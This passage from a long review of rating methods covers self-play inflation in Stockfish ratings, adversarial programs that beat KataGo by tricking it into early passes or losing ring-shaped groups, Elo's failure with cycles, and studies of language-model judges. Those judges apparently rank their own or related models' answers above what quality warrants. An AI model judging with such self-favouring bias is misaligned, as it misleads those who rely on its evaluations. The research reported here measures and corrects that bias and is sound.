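From version 10 to 11, the official gain is within the range of the independent ones. From 16 to 18, the two official gains add up to at most 92 points, while the gains on the independent lists are between 20 and 44. Individual entries are weak evidence, because the index gives no margins of error and SCCT's ratings have errors of about 5 points, but all four columns are well below the official total.

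Self-play alone does not seem to explain the difference, since SCCT shows only 28 points for the same two steps even though its games were also mostly self-play. The openings differ too. Fishtest's developers found that openings which give one side an advantage work better for testing engines, whereas the index uses a conventional book of eight-move openings.

A list by Stefan Pohl comes closer to isolating the effect of self-play, because it uses unbalanced openings and opponents from many developers. Pohl (2026) rated a Stockfish version from January 2026, shortly before release 18, 22 points above Stockfish 17.1. This comparison leaves out any gain between 17 and 17.1, so the 22 points could be nearly all of the remaining official gain or only about half of it. If self-play inflates Stockfish's official figures under these conditions, it probably does so by a factor of less than about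 two, compared with three to five for Leela Zero's chart in 2018.

### Openings, draws and scoring

Top engines now draw most of their games from normal openings, and draws narrow the rating gaps between them. In explaining how strong its program is, the Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scored 58.5%, a lead of about 60 rating points. Counting only the decisive games would give 90%, or about 390 points.

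In *Real engine ELO*, a forum thread opened by De Billoëz (2026), the hobbyist engine tester John Kominek reported how much the rating gap between engines depends on the starting position. He used Chess324, a set of 324 starting positions with the kings and rooks on their usual squares and the other pieces shuffled. For each position, he compared the ten highest-rated engines in his data with twelve others rated about 160 points lower. The gap between the two groups ranged from 84 to 244 points, depending on the position, and the normal starting position of chess produced the third-smallest gap.

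Pohl's openings give White a large advantage. White won 49.7% of the 120,000 games in his January 2026 tournament and Black won 0.8%. The stronger engine can therefore show its superiority by winning as White and drawing as Black.

Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, argued in the thread *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022) that such openings favour Stockfish's way of searching. He noted that Stockfish showed clear progress on lists with unusual openings but not on the two with normal ones, CCRL and CEGT, both run by volunteers. Unbalanced openings make differences easier to see, but they may also overstate Stockfish's progress, since its developers select patches on openings of this kind. Testing the same releases on several unbalanced books that Fishtest has never used would help separate the two effects.

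The same games can give different rating gains depending on how they are scored. In Jouni's 4,902-game match against Stockfish 17, the new version led by 42 points. Counting each pair of games as a single win, draw or loss raises the lead to 85 points. On Fishtest's "normalized Elo" scale, which accounts for how much results vary, the lead is 103. When Pohl rescored his tournament by pairs, the gain over Stockfish 17.1 grew from 22 points to 68. Pair scoring separates engines more clearly, but a reader who compares a pair-scored gain with an ordinary one would mistake the change of units for inflation.

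### Time control and opponents

More thinking time usually narrows the rating gaps between versions. The Stockfish project estimates that a 1% speedup is worth 2.1 points at the short time control and 1.4 at the long one. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 is 227 points ahead of Stockfish 12 with 8 seconds per game, 139 with 60 seconds and 135 with the longest setting. Kominek found that recent versions differ most at quite small search budgets, where the weaker engine still makes mistakes and the stronger one can already exploit them.

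De Billoëz had started the 2026 thread because Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 on CCRL's blitz list but 3,600 on its rapid list, and concluded that at least one rating must be wrong. Kominek replied that neither was wrong, and that the 200-point difference is meaningless because no games connect the two lists. The testers could link the lists by playing blitz settings against rapid settings, but had shown no interest in doing so. The direction of the difference is also arbitrary. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18's rating rises with longer games, from 3,553 to 3,665.

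CCRL also maintains lists for shuffled starting positions. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)* (Banks, 2025) gave Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 4,081 in Fischer Random, where both sides start with the same shuffled back rank, 3,845 in Chess324, and 3,797 on a third list where the two sides' back ranks can differ. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) put Stockfish 18 at 4,103 in Fischer Random, 22 points above its predecessor. By September, its rating had fallen to 4,093 (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). The program had not changed, and the ratings have errors of about 10 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

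The Chess324 list had meanwhile restarted from scratch. Stockfish 18 has 3,829 points on the new list, 16 fewer than Stockfish 17.1 had on the old one. These two ratings can't be compared directly, but four other engines appear in the same version on both lists: Dragon 3.3, Integral 7, Clover 9.1 and Obsidian 16. Stockfish 17.1 led these four by 85 points on average, and Stockfish 18 leads them by 86. Given the margin of error, the true gain could be about ten points, but it is unlikely to be near 46 unless the playing conditions also changed.

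An engine's rating can also depend on which opponents it plays. In the 2022 thread, Kominek recalculated ratings for Stockfish 15 and its rival Komodo Dragon 3.1 from CCRL games, using only their games against each other and against the 14 opponents both had faced. Stockfish came out 3.7 points ahead, although its direct results against Komodo, 5 wins and 51 draws, implied a lead of 31 points. Kominek suggested that Komodo was better at beating weaker engines and Stockfish was better against close rivals, so the list averaged out these differences. The 31-point lead is uncertain because it rests on only 56 games.

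Peter Berger reported a related weakness in the 2026 thread. Berger sometimes plays the latest Stockfish against Crafty, a far weaker engine, from the normal starting position, and Crafty always gets at least one draw in about ten games. One draw in ten limits Stockfish's measured lead to about 510 points, even if the gap on a rating list is much larger. Berger believed developers could remove the weakness by testing against weak opponents more often, while Kominek attributed the draws to the drawish starting position. Games between the two engines from other positions would help decide between these explanations, though Berger said opening books merely hide the problem.

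### Kominek's self-play curves

An experiment Kominek ran on New Year's Day 2023 shows how far ratings can drift when versions stop playing each other. He limited how many positions an engine could search before each move and repeatedly doubled the limit. At limits up to 2^18 positions (about 262,000), he matched every pair of engines and settings within roughly 1,000 points of each other. He anchored the scale by setting an unrelated engine, Gaviota 1.0, to its CCRL rating.

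Above a limit of 2^18 positions, each Stockfish version played only itself at other limits. Stockfish 15 at 2^22, for example, played itself at limits from 2^18 to 2^21 and at some higher ones. The highest limits, 2^28 and 2^29, had the fewest matches connecting them to the rest. At 2^29, or about 537 million positions, a version might have played only one match, of 648 games against itself at half that limit.

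The rating curves for Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4,000 with no sign of levelling off, while those for Stockfish 12 to 15.1 converged and flattened near 3,600. Kominek had no doubt that Stockfish 15.1 (2022) would easily beat Stockfish 10 (2018) in a real match, even though the curves put the older version 400 points higher at the same search limit.

The two older versions were also in the wrong order, with Stockfish 10 above Stockfish 11. When Kominek later matched them directly at 2^29 positions, Stockfish 11 won 123 games, lost 50 and drew 475, a lead of 39 points.

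Kominek traced the difference to how the versions evaluate positions. Up to version 11, Stockfish used handwritten rules. Version 12 introduced a small neural network. With the network, even an engine with a low search limit could always draw from some of the starting positions, which caps the rating gap. If the weaker side draws at least half the games, the stronger side can score at most 75%, a lead of 191 rating points. If the weaker side draws at least 80%, the maximum score is 60%, a lead of 70 points.

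The older versions had no such floor. Each time the limit doubled, the copy with the higher limit exploited new mistakes by the copy with the lower one, and the rating gains added up along the chain of matches. A version could therefore earn a high rating at the top of its chain because its low-limit copies played badly. Gaviota didn't prevent this, since it was connected to the chain only at the bottom, as GNU Go was on the Go server CGOS.

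Kominek's remedy was to play as many matches as possible between different versions, both above and below each setting. He warned that without these matches, systematic errors can be much larger than the published margins of error. Those margins assume the rating model is right and cover only random error, so playing more games within each chain would have made the wrong curves look more precise.

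### Is "inflation" the right word?

Kominek nevertheless objects to calling any of this inflation. Human federations update ratings game by game, and new players bring points into the pool, so the general level can drift. Engine lists fit all the results at once, and he argues that inflation "does not apply" to them. He prefers the terms "compression and dilation". In his full database, older Stockfish versions stretch the scale, newer ones compress it, and the fitted list is a compromise between the two. He also sees the different scales as a phenomenon to understand, while the word inflation suggests a fault to fix.

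Pohl took the opposite view in the same thread. He wrote that computer ratings always inflate, at slow time controls as well as fast ones, and cited the Swedish list SSDF, which had lowered its ratings more than once.

Kominek is right that a joint fit stops points from leaking into the pool, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher rating means more strength against other opponents. Stockfish 10's curve kept rising on matches against its own weaker copies, and Kominek called the result a "phony-rating". The experiment didn't include games between Stockfish 10 and unrelated engines at the same limits, which would be needed to tell whether this was inflation in the strict sense. "Dilation" describes stretched gaps more precisely than "inflation" does, but it doesn't cover the reversed order of Stockfish 10 and 11.

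### Losing the human reference

SSDF, the Swedish chess computer association, once tried to keep its list on the human scale. Its engines played at tournament speed. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) gives the time control as 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves an hour. When the association upgraded its test computers, it played games between the old machines and the new ones to keep the ratings continuous. It also compared the list with results against people and, according to the history Kominek posted, lowered the ratings repeatedly:

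| Year | Reduction in points |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49, then 23 |
| 1986 | 17 to 22 |
| 1987 | about 3 |
| 1988 | about 18 |
| 1989 | about 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

The cuts add up to about 280 points. If the data were good, a wrong starting level would need only one correction. Repeated cuts in the same direction suggest either that the early comparisons with people were poor or that the gaps between engines were too wide, so that each new generation was rated too high. Both may be true. Kominek says the human data were never as good as the association would have liked. He recalls that they came from Swedish club players rated 1,500 to 2,200, mostly playing against dedicated chess computers. But the reason given for the 2000 cut was that the top of the list was too high compared with humans. If the scale was stretched, subtracting 100 points from every engine brought the top closer to human ratings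 but made the weaker engines' ratings too low.

By 2000, PC programs were becoming competitive with elite grandmasters, and within a few years games against people no longer gave useful results at the top of the rating list. Stockfish's developers now call rating their program on the human scale "almost impossible", because a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. De Billoëz assumed that a player rated 700 points lower has no chance even in 100 games, though the Elo formula predicts three or four draws. If Stockfish were 800 points above a 2,800-rated grandmaster, the grandmaster would draw about one game in 50, and five draws would take about 250 games. With a gap of 1,000 points, they would take about 800. A rating calculated from those games would still depend on the formula holding for such large gaps, and Kominek notes that among humans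 the stronger player tends to score less than it predicts.

De Billoëz suggested making a contest between an engine and people fairer by removing the engine's endgame tables and limiting its opening book to what a grandmaster might know. Kominek thought such a contest would need a sponsor with a lot of prize money. Pohl no longer uses the human scale and labels his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo. He fixes Stockfish 17.1 at 3,854.

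Marco Meloni's rating list, discussed in the 2022 thread, still ties its scale to games between people and computers, including games by Schröder's Rebel, which played Viswanathan Anand in the 1990s. To keep conditions comparable, Meloni gives modern engines about two minutes for 40 moves, which he estimates equals two hours on a 1990s Pentium 90 processor. Today's engines enter the list only through games against other engines, so the difference between their ratings and Anand's depends on a chain of engine matches.

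## KataGo's losses to weak opponents and the limits of a single rating

In 2022, a Go program that played like a human beginner won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained this program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo's ratings come from games among its own networks, none of which played like the adversary.

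### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learns from self-play. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Both programs choose moves by searching ahead, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much they search. Such programs normally predict an opponent's replies with their own network, but the adversary used KataGo's. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

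The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

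However, in a direct match without search, the repaired KataGo won only 456 of 1,000 games against the original. Its self-play rating would be about 30 points lower than the original's, and a gate like Leela Zero's would have rejected it.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired version, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule, with the adversary using 600 visits per move.

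| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, which ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

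The adversary that beat KataGo did much worse against other programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary won 3.5% of games against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 simulated lines per move and 6.1% against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits. Those programs may mostly lack the weakness, or the adversary's way of exploiting it may be fitted to KataGo. Results by human players favour the second explanation. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, SAI and Tencent's FineArt in the same way. The adversary also used KataGo's network to predict replies even when it played ELF or Leela Zero, so its predictions were often wrong.

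### What the defences achieved

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, had 0.08% of the program's self-play games begin from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

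Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries to attack each defended program.

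| Defended program | Its visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each round of training protected KataGo against the attacks it had already faced. After nine rounds it beat all the earlier adversaries, and new attacks were harder to scale to higher visit counts. One adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Most of the new attacks still captured a ring of stones, and a human player would barely notice the differences in shape. One attack was different. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for nothing.

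The transformer had trained only on its own games, yet at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played it. Because a different kind of network has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same way of judging positions may never explore the positions it misjudges. This explanation is plausible, but they did not train a strong program without self-play for comparison, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

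The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so these win rates may not hold for 2026 networks. In general, defending against a known attack is easy, but each defended program tested lost to a new attack.

### What the rating predicted correctly

KataGo appears to have been strong in ordinary play despite these losses. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength on the scale used by goratings.org, which rates professional players and had the best human at 3,845. They put KataGo at about 2,740 without search, the level of a weak professional, and at about 4,500 with 512 visits. Results on KGS, where KataGo without search ranked alongside the top 100 European players, roughly agree with the lower figure. The higher figure is less certain because it adds 1,762 points measured in games among KataGo's own networks.

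In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points of territory according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game plus overtime. In the second game, Shin planned to settle much of the board early and protect his initial lead, an ordinary handicap strategy. Three games is a small sample, and the Elo formula does not cover handicaps, but a match on these terms makes sense only if KataGo is clearly stronger on even terms.

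The same scale does not predict KataGo's results against the adversary. GNU Go ranks at 10 or 11 kyu on KGS, well above the adversary. Wang and colleagues estimate that Lee Sedol is about 2,070 points above GNU Go, and that KataGo with 512 visits is more than 600 points above the best human. KataGo should therefore be at least 2,700 points above the adversary, which would give the adversary about one chance in 5 million of winning a game. Even if self-play had inflated that gap by 1,000 points, the adversary's chance would be one in 18,000. The adversary actually scored 97.3%, which corresponds to a rating 623 points above KataGo's.

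KataGo's rating reflected its results against ordinary strong opponents but not against an opponent unlike any in its pool. Large rings of stones are rare in normal games. When two KataGo networks both misjudge them, neither plays to build or attack one, so the mistake decides almost no games and fixing it would barely raise a network's rating.

### Why one number cannot represent a cycle

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, define a game as fully transitive if every three players A, B and C follow this rule: if A has a better than 50% chance of beating B, and B has a better than 50% chance of beating C, then A has a better than 50% chance of beating C. The game is non-transitive if any three players break the rule.

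A single rating per player cannot describe the results among the adversary, KataGo and a human novice. In the table below, each entry is the row player's chance of beating the column player. The 97% comes from the experiment, and the figures for the other two pairings are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| | Adversary | KataGo | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | – | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo | 3% | – | 99% |
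| Novice | 90% | 1% | – |

No three ratings can get all three favourites right, because ratings put the players in a single order and these results form a cycle.

A fitting program will still produce ratings. If all pairs play equally often, the best fit puts the adversary 12 points above KataGo and KataGo 25 points above the novice. These ratings imply that KataGo will beat the novice 54% of the time, but it actually wins 99% of the time.

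The ratings also depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the true win rates do not fit the Elo formula exactly, at least two schedules of games lead to different final ratings, however many games the players complete. Their proof uses schedules in which the pairings form a tree, so that only one chain of matches connects any two players. With three players, this means leaving out one pairing:

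| Pairing left out | Order by fitted rating | Gap from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary and KataGo | KataGo, novice, adversary | 1,180 |
| KataGo and novice | Novice, adversary, KataGo | 986 |
| Adversary and novice | Adversary, KataGo, novice | 1,402 |

Any of the three can rank first. Each set of ratings perfectly reproduces the results it was fitted to, so checking the fit would not reveal a problem. Before 2022, everyone was in the situation shown in the first row because the adversary had never played KataGo.

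Elo can misorder players even without a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues describe a player who narrowly beats everyone and another who narrowly loses to that player but easily beats the rest. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 55% of the time each, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 then averages 55% and player 2 averages 70%. Tang and colleagues prove that when all pairs play equally often, a fitted Elo rating ranks players by average score, so player 2 ranks above player 1 despite usually losing to them.

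### Measuring cycles in real games

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general account of where cycles occur. The height of the spinning top represents strength, and its width represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle. The paper proves that a broad class of games has this shape and tests the prediction on nine games.

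Nash clustering measures the width. It first finds a mix of strategies that no single strategy beats on average, and the strategies in that mix form the top cluster. Removing them and repeating the search gives the next cluster, and so on down. A large cluster means that many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

Czarnecki and colleagues had used computer-generated strategies. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang applied the method to records of human chess in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), drawing on over a billion games from two websites. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one player. Both the size of the clusters and the number of three-band cycles peaked at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700 and were lower on either side of that range. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

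Part of the shape in the chess data may come from the method. When two bands had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the score that Elo predicts, which never produces a cycle. Bands at the extremes have fewer players and probably more of these gaps. Averaging over everyone in a band also hides cycles between individuals.

On the spinning-top account, results among very strong players should be mostly transitive, and Wang and colleagues present the adversary as evidence against relying on that. The adversary conflicts with the account less than it seems to, because it is not a very strong player, and neither rated human games nor programs sampled at different strengths are likely to include an opponent trained to exploit one particular program. But it does show that even when results among the strongest of the usual players are mostly transitive,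 one of them can still be part of a cycle that includes a novice. Nash clustering would put all three players from the table above in a single cluster.

Bertrand and colleagues measure cycles differently, by giving each player two numbers, u and v. Player i's chance against player j is then

P(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j))

If every v is 1, this is the Elo formula on a different scale. For the three players above, the points (1, 0) for the adversary, (−1, 3.48) for KataGo and (−0.69, −2.20) for the novice reproduce the whole table. For example, the expression in brackets for KataGo against the novice is 2.20 + 2.40 = 4.60, which gives 99%.

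They call a game of this form a disc game and prove that, apart from borderline cases, it is either fully transitive or fully cyclic. It is cyclic if the point (0, 0) lies inside the shape that the players' points enclose, as it does here. With more players, one disc game may not reproduce the table of win rates, but a sum of several can reproduce any table, and at most one of them is transitive. If the largest disc game in the sum is the transitive one, the whole game is mainly transitive. On tables of win rates from real games, including chess and StarCraft II, this method predicted results better than Elo.

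### Adding near-copies to a pool

A pool can distort ratings simply by containing many similar players. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example with three players and no cycle in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. They then add copies of B.

With every pair playing equally often, the fitted ratings change as follows:

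| Copies of B in the pool | A's fitted lead over C | Predicted score for A against C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 points | 78% |
| 10 | 88 points | 62% |
| Very many | 49 points | 57% |

Lanctot and colleagues report almost the same prediction for ten copies, 63.1%, while the true figure is 90% throughout. Half of A's games are against C when there is one B, but only one in eleven when there are ten copies, so the fit then depends mostly on how A and C each do against B. From those results alone, A rates 35 points above B and B rates 14 points above C, which gives the 49 points in the last row.

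A lineage is a set of near-copies, so in a pool with a dozen versions of one program and two outsiders, the outsiders' ratings will depend mostly on how they do against that program. When the players beat each other in a cycle, who comes first can also depend on how many copies of each are in the pool. Adding nine more copies of KataGo to the three-player table puts the adversary clearly on top, while adding nine more novices puts KataGo on top.

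Some methods prevent copies of a player from distorting the ratings. Nash averaging scores each player against an equilibrium mix of the pool, in which copies add no weight. Lanctot and colleagues object that it can base the result on a small part of the data. They prefer a voting method called maximal lotteries, which is also unaffected by copies and identifies groups of players that form a cycle. Giving each player several numbers instead of one does not solve the problem by itself, because copies can still distort the fit.

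### Why Elo often predicts well anyway

These failures might be a reason to replace Elo with a richer model. Tang and colleagues compared Elo with such a model on real results, scoring each by its average error in predicting the next game. Lower scores are better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693. The richer model in this table gives each player a set of numbers, extending the idea of the disc game.

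| | Games per player | Elo | Several numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 |
| Chatbots on Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 |

The richer model is clearly worse for StarCraft and tennis. It beats plain Elo in Go, but TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo with one strength number per player, does even better, at 0.632.

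Simulations support Tang and colleagues' explanation that sparse data favours the simpler model. Elo predicted better than richer models when 100,000 games were spread among 1,000 players, but richer models could do better when the same number were spread among only 100. The effect of sparse data also helps reconcile Tang and colleagues' results with those of Bertrand and colleagues, who tested their method on tables of win rates rather than sparse records of single games.

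A richer model might be worth trying on pools built to rate a lineage, since these can have plenty of data. SAI's networks, for example, averaged nearly 800 games each or more. But Tang and colleagues score predictions only on games that took place, so an opponent that never enters the pool doesn't affect the measured error, however badly the model would predict its results. A model with two numbers per player can describe the cycle between KataGo, the adversary and a novice, but only after the adversary has played, and KataGo's own rating games included no results for the adversary.

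## Language-model judges that favour their own family

When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023, they found that GPT-4 was a good substitute for human graders. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite figures in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* showing that it agreed with people 80–85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But Zheng's team also saw signs that judges favoured their own answers. Two explanations followed in 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model could recognise its own news summaries, the more it favoured them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges rated easily predicted text higher than people did, and a model usually predicts its own text best.

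Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models. Both are hard to separate from real differences in quality. A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better, so how often it chooses them reflects both quality and bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a count can be. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions that US doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The table shows four of the judges, with average ranks calculated from the reported win rates and differences.

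| Judge | Share of rival answers it ranks below its own | Its average place for its own answers | Other judges' average place for them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first most often, but the other judges also ranked them highest, so its wins alone are not evidence of bias. GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers first less often, yet its bias was three times that of Claude Opus 5. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

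### Why a judge's own scores measure quality

The last column of that table compares different judges on the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is the right comparison and uses it to measure family preference. The study covers four families of open models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of families on every prompt, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

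A win counts 1 and a tie one half, averaged over the two orders. A judge that changes its choice when the order changes therefore gives each answer half a point. Let P(j,c) be the average support that judge j gives to candidate family c. These averages fill a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. Every comparison splits one point between two candidates, so each row averages 0.5, and each cell can be written as

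P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc

Here b_c is the strength of family c's answers as judged by the whole panel, and g_jc is the extra support judge j gives that family. The strengths sum to zero, as do the g terms in each row and each column.

The obvious way to look for bias is along a row, by comparing a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three. Because the row's four cells sum to 2, the other three average (2 − P(f,f))/3. Subtracting gives

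row contrast = (4/3) × (P(f,f) − 0.5) = (4/3) × (b_f + g_ff)

The strength b_f is still there, so a family that writes good answers makes its judge look biased. Comparing judges down a column avoids this. All four cells in the column contain the same b_f, which cancels, and the other three judges' g terms sum to −g_ff. What remains is

column contrast = (4/3) × g_ff

The two contrasts give very different pictures of the same data:

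| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Row contrast | Column contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi not at all when each judge's scores for its own family are compared with its scores for other families (the row contrast). The two have the same bias when each family's scores from its own judge are compared with its scores from other judges (the column contrast). Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and across the four families the row contrast has a correlation of 0.95 with strength as measured by a Bradley-Terry fit. The two contrasts agree when averaged over all four families, because the strengths sum to zero. A study that reports only a panel-wide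 average can therefore get the right number from rows, but a study that uses rows to identify the most biased judge may instead pick the one whose family writes the best answers.

### How large the family preference is

Averaged over the families, a judge from the candidate's own family gives it 6.7 percentage points more support than the other three judges do (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The difference ranges from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Part of it arises because each of the other judges favours its own family at the candidate's expense. Compared with the panel as a whole, a judge gives its own family 55% support, where an unbiased judge would give 50% on average. This is equivalent to a lead of about 35 Elo points.

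The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Across 72 ways of analysing the data, the lift was always positive but varied from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing Qwen's judge reduced the lift to 3.7 points. Smaller judges from the same families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed a lift of 4.6 points.

Awuni and colleagues say that no judge scored its own output, but they don't say which size of model wrote the answers. The large and small judges scored the same answers, so unless some other model wrote them, one group was scoring its own text. The other group's lift, whether 6.7 or 4.6, would then be purely a preference for other models in its family.

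The judges were also very sensitive to the order of the answers. They chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Random error can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma's rate was 78.8%, so it must often have been choosing by position. These contradictory verdicts count as ties, which dilutes any family preference. Among pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points, but more consistent judges such as Qwen count for more in that selected group.

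Two language researchers labelled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 266, and the panel of judges matched their shared verdict in 57.1% of those cases. Always guessing the most common label would have matched 42.1%. Awuni and colleagues then estimated the same-family effect on the pairs with an agreed label, first without the human verdict and then with it. The coefficient rose from 0.370 to 0.382, which they take as evidence that better answers don't explain the effect.

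But the design all but guaranteed that result. Every pair went to all four judges, so each candidate had exactly one related judge, however good its answer was. Quality and family ties are therefore uncorrelated in the data, and no measure of an answer's quality could have removed the effect. (In this kind of regression, a small rise is normal when a useful variable is added.)

More importantly, the study doesn't report whether people agree with the related judge or the outside judges when the two disagree, although its labels could have shown this. The 6.7 points measure how far related judges depart from the rest of the panel, not how far they depart from people, so some of the extra support may be deserved. The medical study has the same gap because its review by physicians is incomplete.

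For scale, Awuni and colleagues compare the lift with the gaps between neighbouring models on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. The lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps in the top ten, where the median gap is 1.09 points. They note that the lift and the gaps measure different things. A bias of this size could reorder neighbours only if the judge favoured one more than the other, so two models unrelated to the judge would mostly be unaffected.

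The choice of judges changed many individual verdicts. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate disagreed with the balanced panel of four in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference does not explain all of this disagreement, since any change of panel alters some close decisions. Gemma's judge on its own disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, mostly because it chose answers by their position. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

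### When a judge can't tell which answer is wrong

Another way to separate bias from quality is to use questions with known answers and look only at cases where the judge answered wrongly and its rival answered correctly. A judge that votes for its own answer in these cases is clearly mistaken, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the mistake need not come from self-preference. A model that couldn't solve a problem will often fail to spot the error in a wrong solution too. If it guesses, it will vote for its own answer half the time, and earlier methods would have counted all of those votes as bias.

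They therefore repeated each comparison with the judge's wrong answer replaced by another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra support the judge gave its own answer, compared with the replacement, counts as self-preference. For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, other language models decided which answer was worse. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
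|---|---|---|
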